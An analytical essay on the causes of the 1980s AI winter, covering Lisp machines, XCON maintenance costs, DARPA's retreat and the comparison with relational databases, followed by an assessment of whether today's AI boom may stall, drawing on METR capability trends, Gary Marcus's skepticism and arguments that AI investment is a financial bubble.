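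Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described it. Haigh is right about the general direction of events but overstates how closely several of the details matched.

DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot, twelve feet tall, meant to cross the hills outside Denver by itself. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro recalls being called in at the last minute to improve a 300-page proposal for the vehicle that included no technical approach. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987, two years before McDermott's deadline, and the pilot's assistant never reached the Air Force either. But speech recognition made good progress under Strategic Computing, and DARPA-funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving work.

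Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 with its main goals unmet. The government had funded it for about a decade, so McDermott was right that it would fail but wrong about how soon.

By the early 1990s, most of the companies built on Lisp had failed, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both spun out of MIT. Some expert system firms survived by changing what they sold. IntelliCorp, for instance, moved its main product from Lisp to ordinary programming languages and personal computers.

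Large companies lost much, but not all, of their interest in expert systems. Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had both made Lisp machines, left the field. DEC was still running XCON in 1989, and other firms kept a few rule-based systems going.

DARPA cut its AI funding deeply, but in South Korea AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991, with the slump well under way, the main American computing societies listed AI among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover, though they gave it only nine lecture hours.

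A man in McDermott's audience, from one of the fifty largest American companies, said that his group was already trying to drop the term "AI" and was saying "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems." By the late 1980s, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal (2006), calling a product artificial intelligence seemed a sure way to make it fail. Neural network researchers worked under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition."

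Interest in AI fell along with funding. In Google's database of English-language books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often in 2010 as at its peak in the 1980s. Some of that fall reflects a change in terminology, since a book on machine learning might never use the older phrase. Even so, the slump fits the definition of an AI winter as a period of reduced funding and interest.

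### Why Lisp machines failed

Lisp does not require programmers to declare what kind of value a variable holds, so the computer has to check before adding two numbers. On ordinary hardware, these checks could make an addition take five times as long. A Lisp machine did the check and the addition at the same time. Symbolics sold its first model for $70,000, and by 1988 all manufacturers combined had sold perhaps 7,000 machines.

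By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had caught up with specialized Lisp machines. The workstations cost less and could also do other jobs, and companies such as Lucid sold good versions of Lisp for them. The Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

Overhype explains little of this. Sun's machines would have overtaken Lisp machines even if AI researchers had made modest claims, because general-purpose chips sold in far larger numbers and improved faster. Hype probably drew in more manufacturers and investors than such a small market could support, which made the losses bigger. But cheaper computers should have helped anyone who wanted to run an expert system. If the programs had been worth having, their users would have kept running them on Sun workstations.

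### Why companies gave up on expert systems

The programs themselves could not learn, and an unusual case could lead them into absurd mistakes. They were also expensive to keep up to date, as XCON shows. The full version of the DEC rule simplified above has fourteen conditions, according to the University of Auckland notes. One of them lists five VAX models to which the rule does not apply. Whenever DEC brought out a new model, someone had to decide whether to add it to that list and to any similar list in other rules.

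By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year, about a dozen each working day. By September 1988 it had 10,129 rules, 21 times as many as at the start. DEC was building a new rule language to make the changes easier, and in 1989 it had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

DEC could afford its maintenance staff. Even at $200,000 a person, 59 people would have cost under $12 million a year, against claimed savings of $40 million. Most companies had no task on which an expert system could save so much. They had bought software to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up.

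Both overhype and a technical limit contributed to the collapse. People had to write and revise every rule by hand, a limit that would have existed without the hype. But the claim that a few hundred rules were enough led companies to expect a small, finished product. With better information, fewer would have started projects that disappointed them. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, compares the AI boom to the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and says that both had unrealistic expectations. Such expectations explain the size of the AI boom better than they explain why the programs failed.

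### Why DARPA turned away

DARPA's retreat is closer to a pure case of overhype. In Strategic Computing, DARPA assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once computers were faster, but those methods were not ready for the vehicle. DARPA had made vehicles the test case, so failure there counted against the whole program, including the parts that were going well. Kahn's approach of funding research without naming a product would have avoided that, but Congress might not have approved a billion dollars for it.

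Funding politics also played a part. The Reagan administration's budget cuts squeezed DARPA's Strategic Computing program, and in 1987 Jacob Schwartz took over the agency's computing office. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and did not think AI was the next big advance in computing. Roland's history, which DARPA commissioned, concludes that the agency's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and spend their computing money on high-performance machines for numerical work. A different head might have kept more of the AI projects.

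### The comparison with relational databases

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time and in much the same way. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive database prototypes, and start-ups with university connections sold the results. Pioneers of both technologies won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Yet database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

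Bold promotion alone does not explain the collapse of expert systems, since databases were also boldly promoted and did not fail. Haigh attributes the difference to use, because most companies could not develop the skills to run expert systems, while databases became a standard part of corporate computing.

The comparison has a weakness as a test of overhype, because the sellers of expert systems promised more. Database companies promised to store and find records. Expert system companies promised to do the work of doctors and engineers, and Feigenbaum told the public that the nation's economic future depended on expert systems. Databases largely did what their sellers had promised, but expert systems did not. The comparison therefore shows that loud salesmanship was not to blame, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from promises that fail. It also covers only one pair of cases.

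### Hendler's account

James Hendler, an AI researcher who had worked at DARPA, hardly blamed hype. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), he blamed three developments that came together in the 1980s. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarizes them as earlier cuts in government funding, AI researchers' failure to take credit for expert systems, and cheaper hardware.

Hendler argued that the American cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect because approved projects continued. The dates fit this poorly, since cuts made around 1975 should then have hurt most between 1980 and 1985, when funding was plentiful. It is more plausible that the cuts caused a delayed shortage of researchers, since a student whom nobody funded in 1975 could not lead a laboratory in 1985. At the 1984 panel, Schank reported that someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more research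 money than researchers to spend it on. But the boom was also drawing researchers into companies, which would have produced a shortage even without the earlier cuts.

His second point was that expert systems worked in industry but AI researchers "disowned" them and moved to subjects where they had made less progress, so the field lost credit for its main success. Schank did this publicly in 1984, when he told the panel that companies' products were "derivatives" of AI, which people should not confuse with AI itself, and that students were wrong to think a doctorate meant building another expert system. Rule-based software did survive. Large business software companies such as SAP and Oracle later built rule engines into their products, usually without calling them AI. The disappearance of the phrase "expert system" therefore makes the technology's failure look greater than it was, although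 companies selling expert systems did go bankrupt.

The third development, cheap hardware, is the strongest part of Hendler's case about the Lisp machine makers. But it cannot explain why DARPA gave up on a robot vehicle, or why companies that could now run their rules on cheaper computers decided not to.

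## Do past winters predict that today's AI boom will stall?

Forecasters often start with how frequently something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. The reference class for AI winters is tiny, so it gives only a rough starting estimate, which can change substantially with evidence about today's technology and funding.

### Counting winters

On the usual count, two winters have begun in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. If winters begin at random at that rate, an average of 5 × 2/70 ≈ 0.143 should begin in a five-year period, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.143) ≈ 13%. If the first winter never happened, the count falls to one and the chance to about 7%.

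Two AI winters are too few to estimate their rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one winter every 290 years to one every ten, which implies a chance of a new winter within five years of between about 2% and about 40%.

The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts. Leaving out the about twelve winter years, when no new winter could begin, raises the estimate from 13% to 16%. Counting booms instead of years makes a new winter look much more likely, because on the usual account both earlier booms ended in winters. But a count starting in 1988 would include no new winter in almost four decades. There are too few cases to choose well between these methods.

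In 2023 an AI governance researcher put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. The rate of the two past winters would have given about 18% over the same seven years. The researcher went lower mainly because AI systems were already producing impressive results and winning users, whereas the earlier winters had followed a failure to deliver. That is a sensible reason to go lower, but the size of the adjustment was a guess, as the researcher more or less admitted.

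### How good were the old forecasts?

If AI experts have always promised too much, perhaps people should discount what they promise now. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) looked into this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was studying the risks of advanced AI. He read several histories of the field, read many predictions in their original context, and asked himself what he would have believed at the time.

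He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face work with others. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine as intelligent as an average person within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald."

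Muehlhauser thinks the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems, not human-level AI. That leaves only one clear period of hype about human-level AI, which is weak grounds for discounting predictions of it in general.

The famous optimists did not speak for everyone. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Nobody had built such a machine by 2022, so the largest group was right. At a panel in 1961, John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, that computers had a brighter future than Pierce thought. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted." Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and Pierce asked how long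 he would have to wait.

Muehlhauser thought he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the subject for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to them, but that he would probably have sided with Pierce after more than 40 hours.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published a collection of past predictions, but it is a poor sample for a systematic test. Of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser classified, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The compilers also had ties to some of the futurists and tended to include predictions that were easy to find. Some of the early dates that Muehlhauser found were badly wrong. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved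 the date to around 1994. But Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern, and he proposed no rule for discounting forecasts.

A recent forecast, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median prediction that by the end of the year the best AI models would be able to complete software tasks that take a human 24 hours. By March one model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five when she made the forecast. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but someone who had lowered her forecast to allow for hype would have been even further off.

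### The skeptics' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since August 2023 that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, might turn out to be a financial "dud." He repeated this argument in November 2026 in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026).

He first argues that the leading companies train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead for long, and price wars eat up the profits. Three years later, prices are lower and competition is stronger, as he predicted. This is bad for investors but not obviously bad for AI, since lower prices bring in more users.

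Marcus cites a report that one family of Anthropic's Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and companies must also pay for the computers that answer each user's request. He says none of the big AI developers has shown it can make a lasting profit.

He also thinks the models are too unreliable for much of the work that would justify such spending. He points to studies in which companies got little return from AI, and to firms that rehired people after boasting that AI had replaced them. He concedes that the models may be improving but doubts they will improve fast enough to repay the trillions of dollars invested.

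This rests on a claim about the technology. Large language models are the neural networks, trained on huge amounts of text, that run chatbots such as Claude. In Hoffmann's *'Not on the Best Path'*, an interview with the Communications of the ACM, Marcus said these models had reached a "point of diminishing returns." In Fortune (2025), he wrote that progress from simply adding more data and computing power might be stalling.

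Ted Senator was less gloomy when he compared the present boom with the expert systems boom for a 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) wrote that a boom can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did. It can also deflate slowly while people learn what the technology is good for, or prove justified, as the internet boom eventually did. He expected, and hoped for, the slow deflation.

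Some of Senator's parallels are worrying. Expert systems often did only a small part of a professional's job, so even a good one saved little time. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases did not help doctors much, because they spend most of their day on other things. Senator cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, which suggests that many firms were again buying a technology before they had a use for it.

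Other parallels do not hold. Lisp machines sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, whereas the AI chipmaker Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies. Language models can also handle many different parts of a job, which expert systems could not. Senator deliberately left aside the debate over whether the models' technical weaknesses can be fixed, so his comparison cannot show whether progress is about to stall.

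### Is progress stalling?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the most direct evidence on this. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, a month after Marcus wrote in Fortune about AI hitting a wall. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the best models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks, and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

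The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. METR takes a task's true length to be the average time of the people who completed it, although few people may have attempted it and some of them failed. An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the figures to allow for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might distort the trend as well.

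A more serious doubt is that the tests may not resemble ordinary work. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Checking is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when the task is choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

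In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compared projections from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models completed in its own research and 41 times as long as those Google's models completed. He also found that the gap was widening.

Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any three-day job, but it does not show that progress has stalled. By his figures, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's research still grew from June to October, though much more slowly than projected.

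Marcus may have been right that more data and computing power alone would bring smaller gains, since much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning. But his broader claim about diminishing returns has proved wrong for tasks with checkable answers. Models remain weak on tasks that need judgment, and it is less clear how fast they are improving there.

### Is AI a financial bubble?

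AI companies could be worth far less than investors have paid for them, even if the technology keeps improving.

Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in Foreign Affairs in October 2026 that the AI boom was likely to stall. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese version of the essay, he saw four excesses at once: investors had paid too much for AI shares, owned too many of them, built too much and borrowed too much. He accepted that the technology was real and noted that great inventions have often produced the biggest bubbles.

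Part of Sharma's argument concerns circular financing. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. He also estimated that leases and other debts kept off the big technology companies' balance sheets would grow by about $3 trillion over ten years. He expected the bond market to end the boom by pushing up long-term interest rates.

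CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, shows how that could happen. It was losing money and had debts of about $50 billion (Preda, 2026, *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*). Each extra percentage point of interest on that debt would cost it about $500 million a year.

The planned data centers would cost far more than any one company owes. JP Morgan projected in 2025 that data centers would need about $700 billion in 2026 and more than $1.4 trillion in 2030, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The bank thought the big technology companies' own cash and high-grade bonds could probably cover the 2026 amount, but that the 2030 amount would exceed what those sources could supply.

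Several other investors agreed with Sharma that AI was a bubble. In early October Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said the bubble was close to bursting, while Michael Novogratz of Galaxy Digital thought the mania had not yet peaked. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, called it a threat to global financial stability in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (McNamee, 2026).

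Economists were more hesitant. In a conversation with Jared Bernstein, published as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Paul Krugman said he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether the AI boom was a bubble. Bernstein called it "probably a bubble" but still expected AI to make workers significantly more productive. John Higgins of Capital Economics had told Fortune (2026) in March that the bubble in AI shares had arguably already burst, if stretched valuations are the test.

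By mid-November, Marcus thought it was happening. He reported that over six months Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned, and Marcus expected the company to stop propping up weaker AI firms, which might endanger Anthropic's plan to go public.

Six days later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

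So Marcus was wrong, at least for the moment, about how soon the boom would end. But Anthropic's market value of $1.3 trillion was well below the $2 trillion people had once expected. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, but it lost $42 billion that year, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). One strong day of trading shows that investors were still willing to buy AI shares, but it doesn't show that they had priced them correctly.

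### How research could survive a crash

A crash in share prices would cause a winter only if funding and interest then stayed low for years, and the field might still have plenty of money after a very large fall in spending. If spending on data centers ran at $700 billion a year and fell by half, the remaining $350 billion would still exceed the $252 billion that companies invested in all kinds of AI in 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by Senator. Under the 2023 forecaster's definition, such a fall would probably still count as a winter.

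Bankruptcies could help some researchers. When a data center company fails, its creditors usually want to sell or rent out its equipment, so universities and surviving firms could get computing power cheaply while the chips remained useful. Sharma expected many of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to fail and a few survivors to keep developing the technology.

Today's funding also comes from more sources than it did in the 1970s, when the leading American laboratories depended on one Pentagon office. No single official could now cut off all the money, because the biggest technology companies can pay for research out of profits from other businesses, and AI developers have customers who would still want the products after a crash.

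But customers do not yet cover the full cost. A company that loses $42 billion a year needs investors or lenders to keep funding it. If they stopped, it would probably cut the training of new models before the services that bring in revenue, so research would suffer first. Many AI companies also depend on the same lenders and on Nvidia's willingness to invest in its own customers. A rise in interest rates could hurt them all at once.
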